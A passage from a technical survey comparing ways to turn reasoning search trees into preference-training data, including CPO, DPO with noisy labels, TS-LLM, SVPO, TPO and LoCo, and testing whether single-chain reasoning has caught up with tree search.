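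Xie and colleagues found that training can work with imperfect labels. On MATH, accuracy rose from 28.9% to 32.2% with the noisier labels and to 34.7% with ground truth. On GSM8K, it rose from 75.9% to 80.7% with the noisier labels and to 81.8% with ground truth. The noisier labels produced more than half of the full gain on MATH and about four-fifths on GSM8K.

A short calculation explains how. Suppose that a share ε of the pairs is flipped at random, and let m be the DPO margin in the correct direction. The expected loss is

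(1 − ε)[−log σ(m)] + ε[−log σ(−m)]

At the start of training, when m = 0, the correct pairs outnumber the flipped ones, and the average gradient is (1 − 2ε) times as large as with clean labels. The loss is lowest at m = log[(1 − ε)/ε].

| Flipped pairs | Initial push, relative to clean labels | Best margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.39 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

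With 20% of pairs flipped, training still moves the model in the right direction, but not as far. At 50%, the model has nothing to learn from the pairs, and above 50%, training makes it worse.

Correct pairs can outweigh flipped ones only for patterns that recur across many questions, such as "answer the question that was asked". An isolated fact like Poe's enlistment date may appear in only one tree, so there may be no correct pairs from other questions to outweigh a flipped one.

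If the flip rate is known, a developer can correct the loss for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO:

L_robust = [(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

where L(w, l) is the ordinary loss and L(l, w) is the loss with the labels swapped. Xie and colleagues instead soften the label of each pair, and soften it more when the search visited the two steps about equally often. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), ordinary DPO was among the methods most sensitive to flipped pairs, and such corrections made it moderately more resilient.

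Newer methods try to identify which pairs are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each pair is clean, flipped or tied, and outperformed other variants when 5% to 30% of labels had been swapped. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, reduce or reverse the weight of pairs that the trained model contradicts. They also prove that when a correct and a flipped label are equally likely beforehand, any such method errs with probability at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), even if it knows the true margin d. For a margin of 0.4, this minimum is 40%.

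These methods seem less suited to CPO than their results suggest. They were tested on general preference data with swapped labels, where the model has some independent basis for disagreeing with a label. In CPO the model produces the labels itself, so it will tend to agree with its own mistakes.

### When errors reinforce themselves

Reinforcement learning without labels can entrench a model's own errors over longer training. In one common version, the model answers each question several times and earns a reward for agreeing with the majority. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that such training makes a model's already likely answers even more likely. When they trained a model on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, using its confidence as the reward, its most probable answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other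 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong.

On larger datasets, accuracy rose and then collapsed while the self-assigned reward kept rising. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, traced the collapse to wrong majority labels, since performance stayed stable when they removed those labels from training. Supplying true answers for 20% of the questions, chosen where they were likely to help most, closed much of the gap to fully supervised training.

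The number of questions also matters here, but in the opposite direction from CPO's ablation. He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 questions or fewer and consistent collapse with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also found that larger training sets increase collapse. Yet when He and colleagues trained on 32 questions whose majority answers were almost all wrong, accuracy on other problems still improved. Sharpening apparently helped on problems where the model's preferred answer was already right. Something similar could explain how CPO improves accuracy when most of its selected paths end in wrong answers.

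One round of CPO is safer than these methods in one respect, because it sets all its labels before training and so errors can't feed back into new labels. Repeating the search with the trained model removes that protection. When Zhang and colleagues did this on Bamboogle, the accuracy of a single chain went from 29.6% to 32.0% after one round, 33.6% after two and 31.2% after three. This looks like the same rise and fall, although the drop amounts to only three questions.

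Self-evaluation is more reliable when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a puzzle like Game of 24 that involves combining numbers to reach a target. With the model's own verification as the reward, accuracy kept improving, and an instruction-tuned model went from just above 60% to over 80%. A model can check a sum by redoing it, but it has no comparable way to check a date it recalls incorrectly.

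### Checks before training

A developer can find most of these problems before training, using a few dozen to a few hundred questions with known answers.

An audit of the pairs should sample one pair from each of at least 100 questions, because pairs from the same question share their errors. Reviewers should see the pairs in shuffled order with the labels hidden, and mark which thought is better or that neither is. They should record ties separately, since ties waste training but don't teach the model to prefer the worse thought. If the labels favor the worse thought in 20 of 100 decided pairs, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a usable dataset from a hopeless one. Reviewers should check the facts and sums within each thought as well as the final answer.

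Auditing steps automatically takes a lot of computation. A program can compare two steps by completing the solution many times from each, but Xiong, Liu and colleagues calculate that detecting a typical 5-point change in the success rate takes about 1,600 completions per step. With 16 completions, they could resolve between 2.3% and 24.0% of the changes from one step to the next, so a small number of completions will reveal only the steps that drastically lower the success rate.

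The evaluator's AUC is best measured among siblings, the thoughts that branch from the same state. For each state, it is the share of good-bad pairs in which the good thought has the higher score, with ties counting as half. If the good thoughts score 41 and 32 and the bad ones 32 and 14, the AUC is 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. Pooling thoughts from different questions can be misleading. An evaluator that gives 50 to every thought on easy questions and 5 to every thought on hard ones may have a high pooled AUC, although it can't distinguish good siblings from bad ones.

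If the AUC is near 50%, an outside check may help more than a different loss. Chen and colleagues raised CodeLlama-13B's accuracy at comparing database queries from 49.4% to 78.8% on one dataset by giving a score of zero to queries that failed to run. The same check added only 2.3 points on GSM8K, where a program can run and still give the wrong answer. For arithmetic thoughts, recomputing each equation would better match the likely errors.

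Labeling errors can depend on a response's length or format. Chen and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B gave high scores to plain-English explanations that repeated words from the problem, even though the task called for a program. When the model used these scores to revise its own work, accuracy fell to 10.2%, compared with 39.4% for a single attempt. Such errors don't average out, because every affected pair pushes the model the same way. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) therefore tests preference training both on randomly flipped labels and on labels flipped according to length, so that shorter responses tend to win.

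A simple test is to count how often the preferred thought is the shorter one. Across 200 pairs from different questions, a share of 60% would be nearly three standard errors from an even split. Each step should be counted separately, because the last preferred thought is normally a brief final answer. A developer can then try to predict the labels using only length, the final-answer phrase and word overlap with the question. If those features predict the labels well at the earlier steps, the model can lower its loss by learning them and may not learn to reason better.

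## Other ways to turn a search tree into training data

CPO takes its labels from the model's own judgments, compares single steps in each pair, and trains with the DPO loss. A developer can also make each of these choices separately. Other methods take their labels from known answers or from a program that measures progress. Some compare whole solutions instead of steps, and some train the model by imitation or on a ranked list. Nearly all of these methods need a correct answer for every training question, but CPO does not.

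### Labels from known answers

TS-LLM trains by imitation and relies on known answers. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, start with a LLaMA-2-7B model fine-tuned on worked solutions. Training then has four stages, which a developer can repeat:

1. The model samples solutions to the training questions, and a program marks each one right or wrong.
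2. A second copy of the model learns to predict, from a partial solution, how the finished solution will be marked. This copy is the value function.
3. A Monte Carlo tree search uses the value function to decide which steps to explore.
4. The first model trains on the paths that reached a correct answer, and the value function trains again on all the paths, right or wrong.

A trained evaluator can make a large difference to the search. In the comparison below, the fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B model always proposed the steps, and only the evaluator changed.

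| Evaluator | GSM8K | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None (one chain, no search) | 41.4% | 12.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B with a prompt | 37.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5 with a prompt | 45.8% | 21.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B trained as a value function | 52.5% | 64.8% |

With a prompted LLaMA-2-7B as the evaluator, search did worse than a single chain on both tasks. CPO's search uses the same kind of evaluator, though it averages several evaluations, and it beat a single chain on CPO's own tasks. The trained evaluator also beat GPT-3.5, a much stronger model, presumably because it had learned from many marked solutions to the same kind of problem.

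One cycle of training raised the accuracy of a single chain on GSM8K from 41.4% to 47.9%. Most of this gain didn't require a tree. Rejection sampling, which trains the model on the correct solutions among 100 independent attempts per question, reached 47.5%, a difference of about five of the 1,300 test questions. Retraining both models also improved search, from 51.9% to 56.5%. After training, a single chain was still 4 points behind the original search and 8.6 points behind search with the retrained models.

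Zhang and colleagues' path-imitation baseline, TS-SFT, leaves out the known answers and the learned value function, so it also trains on wrong paths, which TS-LLM would discard. CPO's lead over TS-SFT is evidence about training without answers, but gives little indication of how CPO would compare with TS-LLM.

### Step values from Monte Carlo tree search

Xie and colleagues also use known answers, but convert them into values for individual steps. Their search builds the tree through repeated simulations. At each state s, it follows the step a with the highest

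Q(s, a) + c · p(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the step's estimated value so far, p is the model's probability of writing it (adjusted for length), N is the number of visits, and c controls how much the search explores. The second term is large for steps that have a high probability under the model but few visits.

When a simulation finishes a solution, the program scores the answer 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is incorrect, adds the model's confidence that the reasoning is correct, and passes the total back to every step on the route. After many simulations, a step's Q reflects how well the solutions that pass through it turned out. CPO's evaluator instead scores a thought before the search has explored what follows it.

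At each depth of the tree, the sibling with the highest Q becomes the preferred step and the one with the lowest Q becomes the dispreferred step. A solution with T steps yields T pairs, compared with 9T under CPO's rule with 10 candidates. Choosing the two extremes reduces the risk of rejecting a step that is as good as the preferred one.

The process then repeats with the updated model. Xie and colleagues prove that training only on the initial model's samples can fail. If the initial model almost never writes some bad answer, the data will contain almost no pairs that reject it, and nothing prevents a later model from favouring it. On the ARC-C science questions, repeated searches reached 76.4% accuracy, compared with 70.8% when searching only with the initial model. The repeated version also used more than twice as much of the training data, so fresh samples may not explain the whole difference.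 Its validation accuracy rose and fell in cycles, so a developer needs to keep the best version rather than the last.

### Labels from a solver

For some problems, a program can measure progress directly. In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) worked on Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The cube-and-conquer method splits a hard formula in two by setting one variable to true in one half and false in the other. An ordinary solver spends a few seconds on each half, and the method splits any half that remains unsolved. The language model chooses which variable to set.

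To make training data, a Monte Carlo tree search considers six variables at each state. Five existing rules propose candidates, and random choices fill any gaps. For each half of a split, the program runs a solver for one second and calculates

R = log(1 + ε + u + e) / log(1 + ε + u + e + d + c)

where u is the number of variables whose values are now forced, e is the number of clauses eliminated, d and c count the solver's guesses and conflicts, and ε is a small constant. R is close to 1 when the split simplifies the formula a great deal and leaves little work.

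A split's score is R₁R₂ + R₁ + R₂, where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards of its two halves. For the same total reward, the score is higher when the halves are closer to equal. A split with rewards of 0.6 and 0.6 scores 1.56, while one with 0.9 and 0.3 scores 1.47. The best and worst splits at each state form a preference pair. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then writes a justification for each choice without being given the search's ranking.

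Erata and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 4,332 decisions by the larger model and 9,012 preference pairs, then ran it five times on 100 test problems.

| Method | Average solved per run | Solved in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.8 | 46 |
| DPO only | 41.8 | 47 |
| Imitation only | 46.0 | 51 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 47.4 | 53 |
| Best existing rule | 51.6 | 53 |

Imitation produced most of the improvement. The model solved two more problems after DPO, which the researchers consider too few to establish a gain. It still solved fewer problems than a separate program that runs a tree search while solving each one, which solved 56 per run.

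Labels that don't depend on a model's judgment were evidently not enough. Erata and colleagues argue that DPO shifts a model towards preferred decisions but doesn't give it an ability it lacks. The source of the text may also matter. The splits came from existing rules and the justifications from another model, so the pairs may have contained few responses that the 4-billion-parameter model would have written itself.

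### Preference pairs without a tree

A developer who knows the correct answers can make preference pairs without a search tree. Pang and colleagues sampled 30 separate solutions to each GSM8K training problem from LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and matched correct solutions with incorrect ones to make 10 pairs per problem. They trained the model on these pairs with the DPO loss plus a likelihood term, then sampled new solutions from the trained model and repeated the process. They used similar procedures for ARC-Challenge (ARC-C) and MATH.

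| Dataset | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% | – |
| MATH | 12.5% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 20.8% | – |

Fresh samples helped more than extra pairs from the old model. On GSM8K, doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two ordinary rounds. The gains shrank as training went on, partly because the questions stayed the same. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs also fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third, because the model no longer gave any wrong answers to many questions.

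This approach needs at least one correct and one incorrect solution to each question. If a model solves a question 20% of the time, 30 samples will almost certainly include a correct solution. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the chance is 26%. For GSM8K, Pang and colleagues added the dataset's human-written solution so that every problem had a correct one. A tree search might instead find a solution by building on good partial attempts, if its evaluator can recognise them.

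### What the tree adds

Xie and colleagues made the most direct comparison by also training a version on pairs of whole answers. They gave both versions a similar computing budget, the same correctness checks and fresh samples from the updated model.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.9% | 28.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole-answer pairs | 79.7% | 32.9% | 75.3% |
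| Step pairs from the tree | 80.7% | 32.2% | 76.4% |
| Step pairs, with reference solutions in the search | 81.8% | 34.7% | – |

Whole-answer pairs produced 3.8 of the 4.8 points gained on GSM8K without reference solutions, and 14.7 of the 15.8 points gained on ARC-C. On MATH, they performed slightly better than step pairs. The paper's main results of 81.8% and 34.7% come from searches that included reference solutions, so they overstate what the tree contributed.

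CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, was an exception. Fine-tuning the model to answer without reasoning reached 79.3%, compared with 74.8% for step pairs and 63.1% for whole-answer pairs. Xie and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning can introduce errors when a model lacks the relevant knowledge. In one example from another dataset, the trained model was asked what the atmosphere gains as a rainforest is cut down. It reasoned that extra carbon would help plants grow and that more plants would produce more oxygen, so it answered "oxygen" instead of "carbon".

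Step pairs had a more consistent advantage in a similar system. In *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran Monte Carlo tree search on about 15,000 math questions and scored the steps using only the correctness of final answers. Their method, SVPO, also trains a small value function alongside the language model. They started from DeepSeekMath-Base-7B and compared SVPO with imitation and with DPO on whole solutions.

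| Training | GSM8K | MATH | GaoKao2023 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 77.7% | 56.9% | 43.1% | 27.5% |
| DPO on whole solutions | 78.9% | 57.1% | 45.4% | 28.3% |
| SVPO without the link to the value function | 80.2% | 58.3% | 46.2% | 32.1% |
| SVPO | 81.7% | 59.5% | 47.1% | 34.2% |

The third row shows results for SVPO without a term that ties the language model's preferences to the value function. Removing this term reduces SVPO's lead over whole-solution DPO from 2.8 points to 1.3 on GSM8K and from 2.4 to 1.2 on MATH, so step pairs may account for only about half of the advantage on these two datasets.

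Xiong and colleagues, who found larger gains from step-level DPO on long reasoning, also tested it in a model with two levels. A planner writes a short description of the next step, such as its goal, and an executor writes the detailed reasoning. The planner is a small LoRA adapter on the same language model. Both parts learn from step pairs. The average scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B on four benchmarks were:

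| | DPO on whole paths | DPO on steps |
|---|---|---|
| One level | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| Planner and executor | 55.3% | 66.1% |

Step pairs added 7.5 points without the planner and 10.8 with it. For an ordinary single chain (one level), step-level DPO was much better than whole-path DPO. It scored slightly below the strongest method without step labels, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, which reached 60.0%.

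These labels may also be noisy. With eight continuations per candidate, the method keeps a pair of candidates if their estimated chances of success differ by a factor of about 1.5 or more. If the estimates came from simply counting successes, a pair with six and four would just qualify, although that difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. Xiong and colleagues reduce the noise by weighting the continuations with a learned evaluator.

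Step labels seem most useful for long solutions like these, whereas GSM8K solutions usually take only a few lines. Whole-path DPO may also be a weak baseline. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Chen, Liao and colleagues appear to have added a likelihood term to it, and in Pang and colleagues' first round that term improved the result by 11.3 points. A developer should try adding the term before concluding that whole solutions are the wrong unit to compare.

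### Teaching a model when to stop

Shared starting points have a clearer benefit when the aim is to shorten reasoning. In *Think Less, Locally*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced LoCo, which trains a model to stop once it has reasoned enough. Like CPO, LoCo uses pairs of continuations that begin from the same state, but each of its continuations runs to the end of the solution.

The process starts with a correct solution written by the model. A program looks for steps where the model's confidence is low and has just changed sharply, and a larger model judges whether the next step only repeats earlier work. If it does, the program keeps the text up to that point and samples eight new continuations. If the shortest correct one saves at least 300 tokens, it becomes the preferred continuation and the original becomes the rejected one. Both reach the right answer, so the label reflects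 only length.

Yuan and colleagues applied LoCo to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length. LoCo shortened the model's output by 41.7% to 45.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, while accuracy stayed at about 92% on MATH-500 and rose slightly on the other four. It also shortened output by 23.4% to 36.3% on three programming benchmarks, although the training data contained only mathematics.

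They then changed one part of the method at a time. The table shows how much shorter the output became on three of the mathematics benchmarks.

| Training pairs | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest complete solutions | 5.2% | 11.1% | 15.8% |
| Shared start at a random point | 41.5% | 41.6% | 39.5% |
| Shared start, with GPT-5.4 writing the shorter continuation | 35.0% | 31.8% | 36.0% |
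| LoCo | 41.7% | 45.4% | 45.2% |

Most of the reduction came from the shared start, since random starting points worked almost as well as carefully chosen ones did. Two complete solutions can differ in many ways besides length, which makes it harder to isolate the decision to stop during training. LoCo also takes up to three pairs from each question, while the whole-solution version takes one, so the extra data could explain part of the difference.

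Choosing the starting point carefully may protect accuracy. LoCo scored 54.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.3% for the version with random starts, but the benchmark has only 30 problems and scores varied by about five points between runs. The model's own continuations shortened its output more than GPT-5.4's did, perhaps because they were closer to what it would normally write.

### Using more than a binary label

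Ordinary DPO uses only which of two responses is preferred, but a search tree also records how strongly. Xie and colleagues use visit counts for this purpose. If the search visited the preferred step N_w times and the other step N_l times, they set

α = N_l / (N_w + N_l)

and train as if α were the chance that the label is wrong. The best DPO margin, m, is then log(N_w / N_l). With 30 visits to the preferred step and 10 to the other, α is 0.25 and the best margin is 1.10. With equal visits, the best margin is zero, so a pair that the search couldn't separate has almost no effect.

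The rule can also reverse a label. Q determines which step is preferred, but the visit counts depend partly on how likely the model was to write each step. If the preferred step has 10 visits and the other has 30, the best margin is −1.10, and training favours the step marked as dispreferred. Counting such pairs, and perhaps removing them, would be sensible.

SVPO uses the values themselves. Its value function gives each step a score between −1 and 1, and the loss for a pair is

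L = −log σ(m) + max(0, γ − ΔV) + (m − ΔV)²

where ΔV is the preferred step's score minus the other's. The first term is the DPO loss, the second teaches the value function to separate the steps by at least γ, and the third pulls the DPO margin towards ΔV. Because ΔV can't exceed 2, the third term discourages the margin from growing without limit.

The value function can also guide a search after training. A simple step-by-step search that used it raised accuracy from 81.7% to 85.9% on GSM8K and from 59.5% to 64.4% on MATH. As with TS-LLM, training made the single chain more accurate, but search was still more accurate than the single chain.

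Tree Preference Optimization (TPO) trains on a ranked list of solutions instead of preference pairs. Liao and colleagues started with 10,795 mathematics problems that each had one correct and one incorrect solution. Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote eight more solutions to each problem, branching from points along the correct one. ChatGPT then scored every solution from −100 to 100, with the correct solution as a reference.

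Ten solutions with different scores allow 45 comparisons. TPO applies a DPO-style loss to each and multiplies it by

λ = |2^vᵢ − 2^vⱼ| × |1/log(1 + τᵢ) − 1/log(1 + τⱼ)|

where v is a solution's quality score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and τ is its position in the model's current ranking. The weight is larger when the solutions differ more in quality, and when they are near the top of the ranking. For the same difference in quality, a pair in positions 1 and 2 has about 31 times the weight of a pair in positions 9 and 10.

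| Model | DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 28.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 50.9% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 71.9% | 73.4% |

These are averages over four mathematics datasets. TPO's lead ranges from 1.4 to 4.2 points, but some of it could come from training on more solutions per problem rather than from the ranking loss, because accuracy rose steadily as the lists grew longer.

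Liao and colleagues also varied the quality of the rejected solutions in ordinary DPO and found that those with middling scores worked best. They suggest that very bad solutions differ too much from good ones to be useful, while very good ones are too hard to distinguish from the preferred solutions. This result is a reason for caution about CPO's all-siblings rule and about always using the worst solution as the rejected one.

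Training on mathematics also made one model worse at programming. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, fell from 75.0% to 68.3% with DPO and 65.9% with TPO. DeepSeekMath's score rose slightly with both methods, so the effect depends on the model. Developers who want to keep a model's other skills need to test them separately.

CPO could use a ranking loss too, since its search scores all the siblings at each step. But five verdicts produce only six possible totals, so many of the 45 comparisons among 10 siblings would be ties. More verdicts or a finer scale would help only if the evaluator can distinguish the thoughts.

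### Choosing a method

When a developer has the correct answers to the training questions, pairs of sampled solutions are a good baseline because they need no tree. A more complicated method should beat this baseline with the same amount of compute and the same number of training questions.

| Situation | Method to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No known answers, and short reasoning | CPO, with the model's own verdicts and DPO on steps | The model may label its own mistakes as preferred |
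| Known answers, and the model solves many questions | Correct and incorrect whole solutions, DPO with a likelihood term, several rounds | Too few wrong solutions in later rounds |
| Known answers, but the model rarely solves the questions | Step pairs from Monte Carlo tree search, ideally with reference solutions | Expensive search that still finds few correct paths |
| Known answers, and reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens | Step pairs labelled by estimated chance of success | Noisy estimates from too few continuations |
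| Search will still run when the model is in use | TS-LLM or SVPO, which also train a value function | A single chain may remain well behind search |
| Solutions with reliable quality scores | TPO's ranking loss | Loss of skills outside the training task |
| A program can measure progress | Imitation first, then DPO on the best and worst steps | DPO may add little after imitation |
| Accurate but unnecessarily long reasoning | LoCo, with shorter correct continuations from the same state | Stopping too early on hard questions |

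## Testing whether single-pass reasoning has caught up with search

Whether a single chain has caught up with search depends partly on which model runs the search. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared single chains from a CPO-trained model with search on the model before CPO training, and the two were about equally accurate on average. This comparison doesn't show whether search would have improved the trained model further.

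### Four scores and a vote

A full test needs four scores on the same questions:

| | One chain | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | A | B |
| Trained model | C | D |

If C equals B, the trained model's chain of thought has matched the search that produced its training data. If C equals D, search no longer helps the trained model.

Matching B is usually easier than matching D. Training can improve search as well as the chain, because the trained model proposes better steps, so D may be well above B. A chain that reaches B would then still be less accurate than a search on the same model, so matching B doesn't make search unnecessary. The difference may not matter to a developer who can't run a search while users wait.

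C and D can also be equal because training damaged the search and lowered D to the level of C. The strong claim therefore requires that C equals D and that D is at least as high as B.

A fifth score, from self-consistency, shows whether search's advantage comes from the tree itself. Search generates far more text than one chain, and a vote over many chains might make equally good use of the same amount. Feng and colleagues made this comparison with the fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B model that TS-LLM starts from. PrOntoQA, the third dataset below, contains logical deduction questions. The brackets give the average number of tokens per question.

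| Method | GSM8K | Game of 24 | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 41.4% (98) | 12.7% (76) | 48.8% (92) |
| Majority vote | 46.8% (500) | 14.6% (684) | 61.1% (273) |
| Vote weighted by a trained reward model | 52.3% (500) | 50.6% (684) | 83.2% (273) |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 51.9% (561) | 63.3% (412) | 99.4% (190) |

On GSM8K, tree search had no advantage over voting among ordinary chains once the vote also used a trained reward model. On the other two tasks, search was much more accurate and used fewer tokens. A single chain that matches search on GSM8K therefore does only as well as about five ordinary chains with a reward model.

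### Repeated training on Bamboogle

Zhang and colleagues measured all four scores in one small experiment, in which they repeatedly trained LLaMA-2-7B on Bamboogle with CPO. After each round, they tested the model with both tree search and chain-of-thought reasoning.

| Rounds of CPO | Chain | Search | Search's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.6% (37 correct) | 33.6% (42 correct) | 5 questions |
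| 1 | 32.0% (40 correct) | 34.4% (43 correct) | 3 questions |
| 2 | 33.6% (42 correct) | 33.6% (42 correct) | None |
| 3 | 31.2% (39 correct) | Not given | Unknown |

The published table has only one score for the third round, which appears to be the chain's, so it is unclear whether search regained its lead when the chain got worse.

Single-pass reasoning still did worse than search on both the untrained and the trained model after one round of training, but matched search on both after two. This is the paper's best evidence that search had stopped helping, though it would be more convincing on a larger test.

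With 125 questions, however, even the original lead is uncertain. Suppose the chain and the search disagree on 25 questions, with search right on 15 of them and the chain on 10. An exact test on those 25 gives p = 0.42, so chance could easily produce a lead of five questions. If they disagree equally often in the second round, the 95% interval around the tie extends almost 8 percentage points in each direction, so search could still be adding more than it did at the start.

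The two methods may also have reached the same total by solving partly different questions. If each solved 10 that the other missed, a system that always chose the correct answer when either method found it would solve 52.

In this experiment, the chain answered five more questions correctly, while search's score did not change. In a second version, which began with a round of path imitation, the chain rose from 37 correct answers to 38 in that round, while search fell from 42 to 38. (The paper's text describes the fall as 2.7%, but the scores differ by 3.2 points.) Search lost its lead in both versions, but in the second this was mainly because its own score fell.

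Zhang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes the model's outputs less varied, which gives the search fewer paths to choose from. This would explain how a model can improve when it writes one chain but gain less from search.

For example, suppose that before training, a model has a 50% chance of writing a good first step on every question. Ten samples then contain at least one good first step 99.9% of the time. After training, the model writes nearly the same first step in every sample for a question, and that step is good on 60% of questions. A single chain now starts well more often, but ten samples contain a good first step on only about 60% of questions, and even a perfect evaluator can't find one on the rest.

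They did not measure variety, and another possible explanation is that fine-tuning made the model worse at scoring thoughts. The same weights generate and score the thoughts, but neither CPO nor path imitation trains the model to score. A developer can separate the two explanations by having the untrained model score the trained model's thoughts. If search performance recovers, worse scoring was probably the cause. Counting the distinct thoughts among the ten candidates before and after training would test the conjecture about variety more directly.

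### Does training really narrow the outputs?

Later work confirms that training often makes outputs less varied, though the size of the drop depends on the data as well as the method. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its stages of training. They sampled 16 outputs for each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

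| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

The Think version was trained to imitate reasoning written by two other models, while Instruct's data came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's large early loss of variety to this narrow data. Think had little variety left when DPO began, and DPO slightly increased it on three mathematics and programming tasks.

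This pattern fits Bamboogle, where search lost four correct answers after path imitation and gained one after the first round of CPO. The resemblance is suggestive at best, because Olmo's imitation stage used about 2.3 million examples, while a CPO experiment used about 200 paths. Karouzos and colleagues also removed the reasoning before measuring variety, whereas a tree search chooses among reasoning steps.

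Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, which aren't useful. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on an instruction-following test.

Their results on GSM8K show why a smaller benefit from search can be harmless. The base model answered 56% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and the final Think model answered 93%. For every version, at least one of 16 attempts was correct on 94% to 97% of questions. Choosing perfectly among the attempts would therefore add about 40 points to the base model's score but only a few to the Think model's, because the Think model usually found the right answer on its first try.

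Pass@k, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in k attempts, can therefore help distinguish a benign loss of variety from a harmful one. In the harmful case, pass@k falls while single-attempt accuracy rises. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites several studies that used pass@k to detect a loss of variety during reinforcement learning, and sometimes during supervised fine-tuning.

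Training can improve single-attempt accuracy without lowering pass@k. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary reinforcement learning narrows a model's outputs because it both selects and reinforces what the model already tends to write. The paper's remedy changes the reward only for correct solutions, and it improved both measures on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. CPO uses a different loss, so the remedy doesn't transfer to it directly.

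Narrowing can also reduce what a model learns in the next round. In *Search-E1*, Liang, Ma and Chen (2026) trained models to answer questions by looking up Wikipedia passages. They alternated reinforcement learning with self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own successful attempts. To see when self-distillation should stop, they saved several versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and gave each the same further round of reinforcement learning.

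| Version of the model | Entropy kept | Accuracy at once | Accuracy after the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partway through self-distillation | 86% | Below 43.8% | 43.7% |
| End of self-distillation | 69% | 43.8% | 43.2% |

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The last checkpoint was the most accurate at first, but the next round made it slightly worse. Liang and colleagues therefore pick the most accurate checkpoint among those that keep at least 85% of their entropy. The difference after the next round is only half a point, and the 85% threshold may not suit other methods. Still, a developer who plans another round of CPO or intends to keep using search should choose a checkpoint by its search score as well as its chain score.

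### Where extra computation still helped

Search can still help after distillation, as it did on GSM8K after training with TS-LLM. Feng and colleagues tested every combination of the old and new components, which shows which ones gave search its remaining advantage.

| Model proposing steps | Evaluator | Chain | Search | Search's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 41.4% | 51.9% | 10.5 points |
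| Original | Retrained | 41.4% | 53.2% | 11.8 points |
| Retrained | Original | 47.9% | 54.1% | 6.2 points |
| Retrained | Retrained | 47.9% | 56.5% | 8.6 points |

Retraining the model that proposes steps, with the evaluator unchanged, cut search's lead over single-pass reasoning from 10.5 points to 6.2, because a single chain could now achieve part of the gain that used to require search. Retraining the evaluator as well raised the lead to 8.6 points. CPO has no separate evaluator to retrain, which may be one reason search gained less from CPO training.

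Search also scored higher on a second task, in which a much smaller model wrote text to score highly with a reward model. Training raised the chain-of-thought score from 0.39 to 1.87 and the search score from 2.22 to 2.67. As on GSM8K, chain-of-thought after training still scored lower than search before training. Feng and colleagues ran only one round of this training, so their results don't show whether more rounds would have made chain-of-thought match search.

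Xie and colleagues asked whether computation is better used for training or for sampling more chains. They compared a single chain from their trained model with self-consistency on the model they had started from.

| Dataset | Trained model, one chain | Starting model, vote over many chains |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 88.6% | About 84% |
| MATH | About 32.2% | Above 35% |

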